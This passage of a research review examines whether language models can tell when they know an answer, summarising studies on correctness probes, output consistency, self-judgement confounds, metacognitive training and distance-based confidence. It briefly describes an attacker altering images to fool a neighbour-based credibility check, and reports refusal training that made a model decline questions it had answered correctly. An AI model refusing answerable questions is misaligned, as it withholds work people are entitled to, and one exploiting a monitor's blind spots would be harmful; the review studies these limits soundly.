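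On arithmetic, by contrast, the same Qwen model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Averaged over all ten models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.27 higher than the correlation with consistency on arithmetic, but 0.12 lower on the academic and medical questions.

To check whether the difference came from arithmetic itself, Yax and colleagues tested every judge on all five datasets. When judges were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on the academic and medical questions. When they were trained on those other subjects, it tracked consistency on every dataset, including arithmetic. The result therefore depended on how close the test question was to the training data. Yax and colleagues confirmed this for individual questions by using a separate text encoder to measure each question's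 distance from its 100 nearest training questions. As that distance grew, the judge's confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more.

The correlation with consistency peaked early in training and then stayed stable. Later, confidence came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the academic and medical training questions, but not on the held-out categories. The judges had apparently learned how the model performed on particular questions and ones similar to them.

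The probe's position might still have explained this result, because a probe on the final hidden state could pick up consistency from values already prepared for the output. Yax and colleagues therefore retrained all the judges with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. On the academic and medical questions, confidence still correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy, by 0.13. On arithmetic, where confidence had correlated more strongly with accuracy, the difference shrank from 0.27 to 0.02. A signal of how consistent the answers will be is thus available well before the output. The adapter may have helped produce that signal, so the experiment does not show that the unmodified model has it at that depth.

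Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as a form of first-person metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state that exists for any question. They compare accuracy tracking to the third-person knowledge an observer might gain by watching the model perform. A record of success on surgery questions may be a poor guide to how the model will do on philosophy questions.

These results support part of the argument for a dedicated component and weaken part of it. The accuracy tracking fits the argument's third and fourth premises well, because the judges succeeded by learning facts about particular areas, and those facts didn't help elsewhere. But the signal that did generalise, consistency, was internal, and the judges learned to use it from scores alone, without anyone building a component that reads stored knowledge. However, consistency doesn't detect confident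 errors, which are the errors that most need a remedy.

Yax and colleagues also did not compare their judges with an outside predictor that received only the question, a control needed to support the first-person reading. Some questions are easy for nearly every model, and such a predictor might guess that a model's answers to them will be consistent.

### Information in the question

Seo and colleagues ran that kind of control for correctness. They gave a small text encoder only the question and found that it could often predict whether Llama-3-8B would be right. They also removed particular shortcuts, such as the number of possible answers in HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require combining several facts. Without the two-option questions, the AUROC of a probe on Llama's hidden states fell from 0.81 to 0.73, and the encoder scored only 0.55. The probe's lead over the encoder grew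 from 0.12 to 0.18.

The internal information was harder to find when answers were long. When trained and tested on separate domains of a dataset that asks for explanations, the probe scored 0.69, only 0.07 higher than the encoder. A long answer can be right in some parts and wrong in others, which makes both the label and the prediction less clear.

A measure much simpler than the probe did well on new domains. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and averaged its highest probabilities for the first token of the answer. On the ParaRel collection of facts, this average scored 0.69 when training and test questions shared domains, compared with 0.89 for the probe. When the domains were separate, the average scored 0.73 and the probe 0.70. The probe received 4,096 numbers for each question and the simple measure only a few probabilities, so the probe's extra information helped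 mostly on familiar domains. Without the instruction to use one word, the simple measure scored only 0.60 on new domains. Long answers can begin in many ways, which spreads out the probabilities even if all of those answers would give the same fact.

These results support the premise that predictors use whatever accompanies correct answers. They are also consistent with what Yax and colleagues found still works when the topic changes, because the average of the highest probabilities is another measure of how concentrated the model's answer is. Combining this average with the probe raised the score on new domains to 0.76, so each contained information that the other lacked.

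### The model's own judgement

A model tends to endorse its correct answers when asked about them, so a predictor trained on correctness labels might learn to detect whether the model would endorse an answer rather than whether the answer is correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates correctness from endorsement by looking at cases where they conflict. In one example, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and then gives an 86% probability to "yes" when asked whether that is correct. A probe for correctness should score this answer low, while a probe for the model's own judgement should score it high.

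Lu tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept the questions that the model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each, and asked the model in a separate turn whether the answer was correct. The analysis included only firm judgements, in which the model gave "yes" a probability of at least 70% or at most 30%. Lu took the hidden states from the end of the answer, before the model was asked to judge it.

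The simplest way to build a correctness probe from such data is to subtract the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right ones. This gives a direction in the space of hidden states, and a new answer's score is the dot product of its hidden state with that direction. The probe can fail if the right answers in the training data are also the ones the model endorses. Suppose a model's hidden state has only two numbers. The first is +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the second is +2 for answers the model endorses and −2 for those it rejects. If every training answer is either right and endorsed, at (1, 2), or wrong and rejected, at (−1, −2), the direction is (2, 4). It separates these answers perfectly, with scores of 10 and −10. But a right answer that the model rejects, at (1, −2), scores −6, while a wrong answer that it endorses, at (−1, 2), scores 6.

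The real probes made the same mistake. Lu built each direction using only correctness labels from one subject, then applied it to conflict cases from the other. In all eight comparisons, the direction tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. The AUROC for this reversed ranking ranged from 0.57 to 0.87, whereas a probe that tracked correctness would have scored below 0.5.

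Lu then estimated a separate direction for each property. The self-judgement direction compares endorsed with rejected answers, giving right and wrong answers equal weight. The correctness direction compares right with wrong answers, giving endorsed and rejected ones equal weight. When Lu applied these directions to the other subject, the self-judgement direction predicted the model's judgement with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.17 to 0.44, so it too tended to favour endorsed errors. The difference remained after Lu controlled for answer length and probability, which suggests that the self-judgement signal contains more than output consistency.

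Even on a single subject, the correctness direction usually failed on the conflict cases. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, where it predicted correctness better than chance. This shows that the method can detect correctness when a suitable signal is present.

Lu's finding supports the premise that a correctness label does not determine what a predictor learns. It also complicates the next step of the argument, because the misleading correlate here is inside the model and carries over to new subjects, so good transfer is weak evidence that a probe detects truth. However, the conflict cases are selected from questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and Lu does not estimate how common such cases are in ordinary use. The directions are also simple differences between averages, and a more flexible predictor might separate correctness from endorsement better.

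### Learning a success rate without learning weaknesses

The experiments so far concern single questions, but Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, studied whether models can identify the kinds of task they are bad at. A vision-language model takes images as well as text, and it may count objects well but misread charts. Kim and Moon gave 27 open and 6 proprietary models a description and two examples of each kind of task, then asked each model how many of 100 such questions it would get right.

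Kim and Moon compared the predictions of the open models they analysed for two kinds of task. The predictions correctly identified the kind that was harder for the model 52% of the time, close to chance, while the average accuracy of the other models identified it 94% of the time. Tasks that are hard for one model are mostly hard for all of them, but the predictions did not reflect even this shared difficulty.

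Kim and Moon next gave the models a record of their past answers. With 15 answers for a kind of task, each marked right or wrong, the average error of the models' predictions fell from 22 to 12 percentage points. With the same answers unmarked, it fell only to 19. The models gained mainly from seeing how often they had been right, and their predictions mostly repeated that rate.

Training on outcomes had a similar effect. Kim and Moon fine-tuned three open models to predict their own accuracy and tested them on types of task not included in the training. As a control, they also trained each model on the accuracy of a different model, chosen for its different strengths and weaknesses. Before training, the three models overestimated their accuracy by 13 to 16 points. After training on their own results, their average predictions were within about 2 points of their actual accuracy. The controls'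 predictions instead moved towards the other model's accuracy. The two models trained on a weaker model's results underestimated their own accuracy by 8 and 9 points, and the one trained on a stronger model's results overestimated its own by 8.

The models learned how well they performed overall, but not where they were weak. When asked which of two unfamiliar kinds of task they would do better on, they chose correctly 48% to 68% of the time. Two of the three did better after training on the other model's results than after training on their own.

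A stricter test uses pairs of tasks where the model finds the usually easier task harder. Predicting from general difficulty is wrong on every such pair. The models trained on their own results were right on 39% to 63% of these pairs, around chance. Training was still useful when Kim and Moon used the predictions to decide which tasks to hand to a stronger system. On a scale where random order scores 0 and perfect order scores 1, it raised the average score from 0.10 to 0.59. But training on another model's results scored 0.49, and using the other models' average accuracy scored 0.84.

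This clearly supports the premise that trained predictors can succeed through something general and then fail on new topics. Training used only about 1,600 prompts per model, drawn from 21 to 25 kinds of task and a set of image conditions such as blur, and a broader set might teach more. A linear probe on the model's hidden states before it began solving also revealed little about its particular weaknesses, so the difficulty was not just in putting them into words.

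The probabilities that models gave to their own answers reflected those weaknesses better than their advance predictions did. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind, without feedback on correctness, and averaged the probability it gave to its answers. To control for general difficulty, they measured how much better or worse the model did on each kind than the other models' average would predict. They adjusted the answer probabilities in the same way and correlated the two adjusted measures. The average correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.12 for the advance predictions. Other models' answer probabilities gave a correlation of −0.01, so the signal did not come from the questions alone.

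As with output consistency, the model produced the useful signal in the ordinary course of answering, without a component that inspects stored knowledge. But the model has to attempt some questions first, so one could still argue that a system needs another source of information to identify its weaknesses before it attempts a task. It is unclear whether a map of stored facts would help with a skill such as reading a blurred chart.

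### Training that improves access to internal signals

Using Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment (ESMA), described earlier, Park and colleagues found broader transfer than the vision study did, but they tested yes-or-no reports about single questions. They scored these reports with d′, where 0 is chance and about 1 is moderate.

They trained models only on TriviaQA and then tested them on three other question sets. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the score rose from 0.30 to 1.12 on FreebaseQA, from 0.19 to 0.79 on NQ Open and from 0.39 to 0.66 on WebQuestions. 3B and 7B models also improved on all three. Training in English also helped in other languages, though less. The 1.5B model's score rose from 0.08 to 0.29 in Chinese, from 0.27 to 0.42 in Korean and from 0.49 to 0.63 in Spanish.

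Park and colleagues tested whether the models had only learned how to respond to one kind of prompt. They asked for an answer but told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, an instruction that ESMA training had never included. They counted that reply as a "no" and any other reply as a "yes". After ESMA training, the share of cases in which the "yes" or "no" matched the model's correctness rose from 52% to 65% for the 1.5B model and from 60% to 78% for the 3B model.

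This counts against the premise that what a model learns from correctness labels fails on new material. It is weaker evidence that the reports depend on internal signals, because all the new datasets consist of short factual questions, and some cues, such as how obscure a person or place is, would be useful in all of them. The d′ score corrects for a general tendency to say "yes", but not for question difficulty. A comparison with an outside predictor would also help here. The experiment with invented events, described earlier, controls for such cues better, though not completely.

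The same correctness marks can also produce very different results depending on how training uses them. Park and colleagues compared several methods on the 1.5B model. In the table, PPO and GRPO are common forms of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded outputs more likely.

| Training method | Score for self-reports (d′) | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 42.9% |
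| PPO | 0.31 | 42.9% |
| Supervised training on "yes" and "no" labels | 0.40 | 38.8% |
| Calibration fine-tuning | 0.43 | 41.8% |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 42.8% |
| ESMA | 0.93 | 41.9% |

Park and colleagues attribute ESMA's advantage to its reward, which scores the answer and the report together. Standard gradient training treats them as unrelated inputs and updates the model on one at a time. Supervised training on correctness labels reached less than half of ESMA's score. A predictor may therefore perform poorly without having learned all it could from its labels.

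The table also shows why calibration is a poor substitute for discrimination. Calibration fine-tuning mostly taught the 1.5B model to state less extreme confidence. It reduced the model's expected calibration error from 80% to 8% but raised the score for self-reports by only 0.23.

Park and colleagues then applied only the largest 10% of ESMA's weight changes, which raised the score from 0.20 to 0.75, about three quarters of the full gain. They suggest that a specialised subnetwork for metacognition may exist, which would be a trained counterpart to the dedicated component. But large changes are likely to have large effects anyway, and the experiment does not show that these weights serve only self-monitoring.

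*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* gives more direct evidence about the internal signals that training uses. It tests Llama-3.1-8B on stating its confidence in an answer and on deciding whether to answer a question or delegate it. The researchers compared the stated confidence with the model's uncertainty over the answer options when it answered directly in a separate pass.

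The two already agreed better than chance before any specialised training. Fine-tuning on the delegation task then improved the confidence reports, even though its labels were only "answer" and "delegate". It also made the model's uncertainty easier to recover from its hidden states as it reported its confidence. The researchers conclude that the model already had a signal of uncertainty, and that training directed this signal into its reports and decisions. When they altered hidden states along the relevant directions, the confidence reports changed while accuracy stayed largely the same.

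Training a model to decline questions it can't answer does not always improve its self-reports. Park and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions within its estimated knowledge and refuse the rest. It worked well by its own measure, raising refusal from 15% to 93%. But the score for yes-or-no reports fell from 0.44 to −0.24, meaning the model became slightly more likely to say it knew an answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

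The two studies use different standards, which may account for some of the conflict. Park and colleagues compared reports with the correctness of the answers, while the Llama experiments compared confidence with the model's own uncertainty. By the second standard, a model that assigns 97% probability to a wrong option and reports high confidence has described its state accurately. The Llama result is therefore good evidence that training can improve access to an internal signal, but it does not show that the signal would reveal a confident error.

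## Reading confidence from the geometry of representations

Another way to judge whether a model knows an answer is to measure how close the question is to material the model has learned. If the hidden state for a question about the Java Trench lies among those of questions the model can answer, the model may know this answer too. If the hidden state lies far from all of them, the model is probably guessing. This approach resembles the design written earlier as f(h, M), with M as a set of reference examples or a summary of them. It might also work without correctness labels, because distance from familiar material does not depend on which answers were right.

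### Three kinds of geometry

Researchers use "geometry" for at least three different things. Most measure the positions of hidden states, which are points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. They can measure how far apart two states are or how tightly a group of them clusters. These positions reflect only the knowledge that the input has activated.

Geometry can also mean how the weights arrange the associations a model has learned. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, contrast two ways of storing the fact that two items belong together. In associative memory, each item u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), and a separate matrix W records the pairs:

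score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

The score is high only if u and v appeared together in training. Geometric memory needs no table of pairs, because the positions of the vectors carry the information:

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v)

Suppose a model learns that A belongs with B and that B belongs with C, but never sees A with C. An associative memory with perpendicular vectors gives A and C a score of 0. A geometric memory might represent A, B and C as vectors of length 1 at angles of 0°, 30° and 60°. The two learned pairs then each score cos 30°, or about 0.87, and A and C score cos 60°, or 0.50.

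Noroozizadeh and colleagues found signs of geometric memory in a path-finding task on a large graph, where many separate paths branch out from one root. The model memorised every link and practised some complete paths. It then had to produce the path from the root to an endpoint whose full path it had never seen. With a lookup table, choosing the right first step means chaining one lookup for every link in the path. Training gave no guidance on the steps in between, so learning time should grow exponentially with the length of the path. The model nevertheless succeeded on very large graphs. Its vectors reflected how near two nodes were in the whole graph, which turns a long chain of lookups into something like choosing a direction on a map.

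This difference affects how a monitor can check what the model has stored. In an associative memory, a monitor cannot tell from the positions of the vectors which facts are stored, so it has to read W. In a geometric memory, the positions roughly indicate which facts are stored, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that such storage may invent associations. In the example, a monitor that accepted every score above 0.4 would treat the link between A and C as a learned fact. It is unclear how much this applies to chatbots, because the experiments used abstract graphs rather than facts in ordinary language. The memory of the transformers, the type of network behind most language models, was also less geometric than that of a much simpler model.

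Finally, geometry can refer to the shape of the training-error landscape over parameter space. Each point in this space is one setting of a model's weights, and the landscape's height at that point is the training error. A trained model is a single point, so a researcher would have to change its weights and record how the error changes to learn the shape around it. Measuring hidden states while the weights stay fixed does not reveal this shape.

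### Distance and density

Most distance-based scores start from hidden states h(1), h(2) and so on, which come from examples the model has already processed. The simplest score for a new hidden state h is its distance from the closest of them:

nearest-neighbour distance = minᵢ ‖h − h(i)‖

A common variant uses the distance to the k-th nearest example, which makes the score less sensitive to a single stray point. This distance is also a rough measure of density, since it is shorter in crowded regions. Some regions are sparser than others, so the local outlier factor compares a point with its neighbours. *Unsupervised Approaches for Out-Of-Distribution Dermoscopic Lesion Detection* (2021), which applies this method to skin images, defines a point's reachability as one divided by the distance to its k-th neighbour. If that distance is 6 for a new point and 2 for each of its neighbours, the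 point is a third as reachable as they are, and probably unfamiliar.

The Mahalanobis distance replaces the individual examples with their average μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how widely they spread in each direction:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

In one dimension, this is the ordinary distance from the average divided by the standard deviation. A point 6 units from the average counts as close if the examples typically vary by 6 units, and as far if they typically vary by 1.

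A centroid score compares the distances to the averages, or centroids, of two groups a and b:

score for a = exp(−‖h − μₐ‖) / [exp(−‖h − μₐ‖) + exp(−‖h − μᵦ‖)]

These scores can disagree with a classifier's confidence and with one another. Take two equally common classes on a line, with averages at −2 and 2 and a variance of 1. For a new point x, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the right-hand class is:

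[(x + 2)² − (x − 2)²] / 2 = 4x

| Position x | Classifier's probability for the right-hand class | Squared distance to the nearest average | Centroid score for the right-hand class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 0 | 98.2% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 64 | 98.2% |

At x = 10, the odds are e⁴⁰ to 1, so the classifier assigns almost all the probability to the nearer class. But the point lies eight standard deviations from that class's average, and neither class would normally produce anything like it. The high odds mean only that the nearer class fits the point less badly than the other. The squared distance of 64 shows that the input is unfamiliar. The centroid score shows which side the point is on but not whether it is familiar, because moving right from 2 to 10 adds the same amount to both distances and leaves their difference unchanged.

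Density Softmax, a method described in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2024), corrects this kind of overconfidence. It multiplies every logit by an estimate of how dense the training examples are near the input. At x = 10, the logits of the two classes could be 20 and −20. A density factor close to 0 shrinks both to nearly 0, which moves the probabilities to about 50% each. At x = 2, where the examples are dense, a factor close to 1 leaves the prediction almost unchanged.

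These measures can't detect a falsehood that the model has learned firmly. If training put a wrong fact at x = 2, it would have a distance of 0, a high density and a classifier confidence of 99.97%, just as a true fact there would.

### Neighbours in image classifiers

Distance-based confidence began with image classifiers. *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* (2017) measured the density of points around an input in a network's internal space, and this score did better than traditional confidence scores on every task tested. Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, describe a method that finds the training images with the most similar activations to a new image at each layer and checks their labels. With 25 neighbours at each of three layers, for example, there are 75 in all. If 70 of them are labelled "7", the prediction "7" has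 five mismatches. The method then counts mismatches for a separate set of labelled images. If 90% of those images have more than five, the prediction receives a credibility of 0.9.

A network trained on handwritten digits gave medium or high confidence to many pictures of letters, which belonged to none of its classes, but credibility was low for all of them. However, the method has the weakness expected from the example above. Papernot and Frosst explain that an attacker can alter an image until its activations resemble those of training images from the wrong class. Its neighbours then agree on the wrong label, and credibility is high.

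*Machine metacognition improves classification performance and uncertainty quantification* applies a similar idea to melanoma, a skin cancer. The researchers trained a network on 10,000 magnified images of skin and extracted the activations of its next-to-last layer. They used each image's nearest neighbours to calculate a measure of neighbourhood consistency, which they treat as a second-order signal of how familiar the image is. They compared simple classifiers given the network's output probabilities, the neighbourhood measure or both. Adding the neighbourhood measure to the probabilities substantially improved sensitivity and helped most with the network's high-confidence errors.

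That is encouraging, because checking outputs for consistency misses confident errors. An image can lie well inside the region the network classifies as harmless and still have neighbours that don't fit the prediction. However, the simple classifiers needed labelled examples to learn how to use the neighbourhood measure. The method is also hard to transfer to language models, because an image classifier has a short list of classes and a labelled training set to search, while a language model has no such classes and a researcher has to decide which past texts count as neighbours of a question.

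### Correct and incorrect answers as two clusters

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, looked for a geometric sign of correctness in 11 language models with between 124 million and 14 billion weights. Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, which has right and wrong answers to 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The models read these answers rather than writing their own, and the researchers took the hidden state at the last token of each answer.

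Cho and colleagues then applied partial least squares, a method that finds the directions in which hidden states vary most closely with the labels "right" and "wrong". Results were best with 2 to 8 directions and worsened with more. For GPT-2, an old, small OpenAI model, AUROC fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32, because the extra directions mostly contributed noise. Using only these few directions, the centroid score came within 0.02 of a trained linear probe on all nine models they compared. An earlier abstract of *The Confidence Manifold* gave a range of 3 to 8 dimensions and an AUROC of 0.90 for centroid distance, matching trained probes.

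Moving a model's hidden states along the direction between the two groups also changes its answers. Qwen2-7B's error rate on TruthfulQA was 61% when the researchers pushed its hidden states towards the wrong answers and 52% when they pushed them towards the right ones. Pushing them in a random direction changed the error rate by less than one percentage point.

The centroids used in this kind of detection have to be learned, because each one is the average of answers that somebody has marked right or wrong. Cho and colleagues nevertheless describe the detection as "geometric rather than learned". It is an ordinary correctness predictor, g(h), with a very simple rule, which makes the contrast between the two designs less clear. The simple rule does reduce the number of labels needed. On GPT-2, 25 labelled examples were enough to reach 90% of the AUROC obtained with the full dataset.

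Geometry revealed very little without labels. The table gives the AUROC on TruthfulQA for several measures that use only hidden-state positions, and the best result from a method that uses labels.

| Measure | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the hidden-state vector | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Distance to the nearest cluster | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
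| Best method with labels | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Density helped little even with labels. In one comparison, the ratio of right-answer density to wrong-answer density around a point scored 0.70, while the centroid score reached 0.77. Cho and colleagues conclude that right and wrong answers differ in where they lie, not in how densely they are packed. This is evidence against the idea that a model's knowledge shows up as dense regions of its hidden-state space, at least for completed answers to these questions.

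The centroids also failed to carry over from one dataset to another. Predictors fitted to TruthfulQA alone had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. They scored below chance on HaluEval, a collection of hallucinated and correct answers. A predictor fitted to HaluEval itself reached 0.99, but the direction it used was almost perpendicular to the one fitted to TruthfulQA. Training on several datasets together greatly improved transfer, raising Qwen2-7B's average AUROC on datasets left out of training from 0.66 to about 0.91. This improvement came from a broader set of labels, without any component that reads stored knowledge.

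One result favours hidden states over the model's own verdict. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the centroid score for Qwen2-7B reached 0.93, while P(True), the model's own estimate, scored 0.48. On three ordinary datasets, the two were within about 0.03 of each other. Similar averages in Lu's experiments tended to track whether a model endorsed an answer, but endorsement can't explain the centroid's success on TruthfulQA, where it was no better than chance. However, the labels record whether a supplied answer is correct, not whether the model can produce a correct one. A model might recognise that "Sydney" is the wrong answer when shown it, yet still say "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia.

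### The Knowledge Landscape hypothesis

In *Knowing Before Speaking*, Kim (2026) makes the more ambitious claim that, before a model produces any output, its processing of a question shows whether it knows the answer. The Knowledge Landscape hypothesis describes well-learned facts as valleys that draw a signal in, and unlearned material as flat plains where the signal disperses. Kim defines the landscape as a structure in parameter space, with valleys where training examples are frequent. If the landscape could be measured, it would be close to the description M that a self-monitoring component is supposed to read.

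The experiments measure the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer and the variance of the numbers in each layer's hidden state at the question's last token. Both come from running a model with fixed weights, so neither measures the shape of parameter space. Entropy also underlies output consistency and requires no theory of valleys and plains.

Kim classified trivia questions as known if the model's most probable answer was correct, and as unknown otherwise. For Qwen2.5-7B, with 300 questions of each kind, the average entropy was 0.46 for known questions and 2.17 for unknown ones. The variance of the hidden states at layer 27 was 6.50 for known questions and 5.20 for unknown ones. One might expect the opposite if signals converge for known facts and disperse for unknown ones. The hypothesis only required the variances to differ, so a difference in either direction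 would have supported it. Kim attributes the higher variance to known facts activating a richer and more distinctive pattern.

The paper also reports that the difference peaks at a similar depth in two models, 61% of the way through one and 69% through the other. But it places the peak for Qwen at layer 27 in one passage and at layer 20 in another. Only layer 20 fits the claim of similar depth, so that claim needs another test.

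To look for a causal role, Kim used patching, which replaces part of a model's processing of one input with its processing of another. The experiment paired known and unknown questions of the same type, such as the capitals of France and Burkina Faso, and mixed their hidden states at layer 20:

h = (1 − α) h(unknown) + α h(known)

As α rose from 0 to 1, the average entropy over 20 pairs fell steadily from 0.254 to 0.163. But entropy fell in only 65% of the pairs, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.165). The steady decline in the average adds little evidence, because all its points come from the same 20 pairs.

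A simpler explanation is also possible. A hidden state from the question about France may carry the answer "Paris" with it, making the model confident in "Paris" but no more confident about Burkina Faso. When the known state was fully patched in, average entropy matched Kim's baseline for the known questions, which fits this explanation. The model was also not very uncertain about the unknown questions before patching, since its average entropy on them was lower than on the known questions in the main experiment.

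Kim then built a system that declined to answer when either signal passed a threshold. Out of 200 questions, it declined 29, including 20 that the model would have answered incorrectly. Accuracy was 69.6% on the questions it answered, compared with 64.0% on all 200, but the system missed 52 of the model's 72 wrong answers. Plain output entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.633 for the hidden-state signal. The system needed no trained probe, but Kim set its thresholds using 100 calibration questions with known answers.

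The hidden-state rule is also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because it declined questions with a variance above 10.5 even though known questions had higher variance on average. Very high and rather low variance might both indicate a likely error, but Kim offers no account of the landscape that predicts this. The study is decent evidence that entropy before the first word helps predict errors, but it gives little reason to think that the geometry adds much.

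### Errors built on real associations

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model represents a firmly learned falsehood internally the same way it represents knowledge. They had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model may wrongly answer "Chicago" because texts about Obama often mention that city. For a person it knows nothing about, it may just name a plausible city.

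To tell these errors apart, the researchers stopped attention from carrying information about the subject, here Obama, to the rest of the sentence, and measured how far the output distribution moved. They called an error an associated hallucination if the distribution moved more than it did on average for correct answers, and an unassociated one if it moved less. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

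The subject influenced the output in similar ways in the correct answers and the associated hallucinations, and the hidden states from which the model produced its answer largely overlapped. The hidden states for the unassociated hallucinations formed a separate cluster. At layer 25, the average cosine similarity between pairs of these states was about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 among the correct answers and among the associated hallucinations. (A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.) Without information about the subject, the model's state mostly reflects the wording that all prompts of that type share.

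The guesses lay close together and the recalled facts were spread out, so a short distance to the nearest neighbour could be a sign of guessing. It would be the reverse if hidden states were isolated when the model lacked knowledge. The higher variance that Kim found for known questions also suggests that recall makes a hidden state more distinctive. A distance-based monitor would therefore have to compare a question's hidden state with states that signal knowledge, not just with any the model has processed before.

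The following table shows the AUROC of several methods for separating LLaMA's correct answers from each type of error. The probes were trained on labelled examples of the same type of error.

| Method | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
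| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Training the model to refuse questions had the same limit. After they trained LLaMA to refuse prompts that led to unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of new prompts of that type, but also 29.5% of the prompts it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of prompts of that type.

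Part of the resemblance comes from the definition, because an error counted as associated only if it depended on the subject at least as much as a typical correct answer did. The researchers acknowledge this, and point out that interventions on the hidden states, which were not used in the sorting, showed the same similarity. An AUROC of 0.69 is also better than chance, so some trace of the error remains. About 84% of LLaMA's errors were of the type that is easier to detect. Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects, though. They made up 14% of all completions for the most popular third of subjects and 1% for the least popular, and people probably ask more often about famous subjects.

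The results seem to conflict with those of Cho and colleagues, who used centroids to identify common misconceptions very well. The timing may explain much of the difference. Cheang and colleagues mostly studied models just before they answered, whereas Cho and colleagues studied a hidden state after the model had read a complete answer. The later state can reflect a comparison between the question and the answer, which Kumaran and colleagues likened to recognition. The wrong answers also differed in origin, since people selected those in TruthfulQA while LLaMA and Mistral generated their own. A model may be better at detecting someone else's mistake than one that its own associations have just produced.

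This is a serious problem for a component that reads stored knowledge. The association between Obama and Chicago is real, and an accurate description of the model's knowledge would include it. The component would need to identify the association as being about where Obama lived, not where he was born, but a measure of the association's strength doesn't contain that information.

### Distance to an agent's memories

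A language model's knowledge is hard to inspect because it is spread through the weights. Some systems also keep a separate memory of past conversations as short texts, which they search when a user asks a question. Anyone can inspect this memory directly and calculate how far a question lies from everything stored in it. Zhechev, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Agent Memory*, used this distance to predict whether five such systems would answer correctly.

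They turned the conversations, the stored memories and the questions into vectors with the same text encoder. Their basic measure was the distance from the question q to the closest memory m:

distance = minₘ d(q, m)

Here d is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. They combined this with 24 other features, such as the density of memories around the question and how closely the memories matched the original conversation. They then trained a simple classifier on correctness labels to weigh the features.

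Over 2,367 pairs of questions and systems, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.640. A baseline that used only the type, length and content of the question scored slightly higher, at 0.655. Some systems were more accurate than others, and a classifier could exploit this if the systems' memories looked different. A predictor given both the question and the system scored 0.679, and adding all the geometric features raised this to 0.681. The 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.010 to 0.014, so the gain was not significant.

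The pooled figure combines question types with very different results. On questions about something the assistant had said in a single conversation, geometry reached 0.841. Correct answers had an average distance of 0.38 to the nearest memory, and wrong ones 0.62. But knowing which system was answering gave 0.826 without any geometry. On questions about facts that had changed during the conversations, the distances were practically equal, at 0.456 and 0.454. One possible explanation is that an outdated memory, such as someone's old address, is just as close to the question as the current one, but Zhechev and colleagues did not confirm the cause.

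Even within individual systems, geometry scored only between 0.55 and 0.66. This result matters because controlling for the system may be too strict. If a system fails because it stores too little, its identity and its geometry carry the same information, and the control attributes all of it to identity. The choice of memories clearly affected accuracy. With GPT-4o mini as the answering model, one system was right 75% of the time when it received the 15 memories closest to the question, and 11% of the time with 15 random ones. Closeness therefore helps in choosing which memories to use, even though it is a poor predictor of whether the answer will be right.

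These vectors came from a separate text encoder, so the study does not show what a language model could learn from its own hidden states or weights. But it suggests that direct access to the memory store is not enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly. A nearby memory may lack the necessary detail or be out of date, and the model may misuse a memory that contains the answer.

### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

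Even a perfect reading of the facts a model has encoded would not show which of them it can recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They built a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, and collected more than four million answers from 13 models.

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model, given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, usually supplies the fact when completing the sentence or usually does so when answering a question about it. They count a fact as known if the model, without the passage, answers each of four questions correctly more than half the time. Two of the questions ask for the club and two ask for the band, in different wordings.

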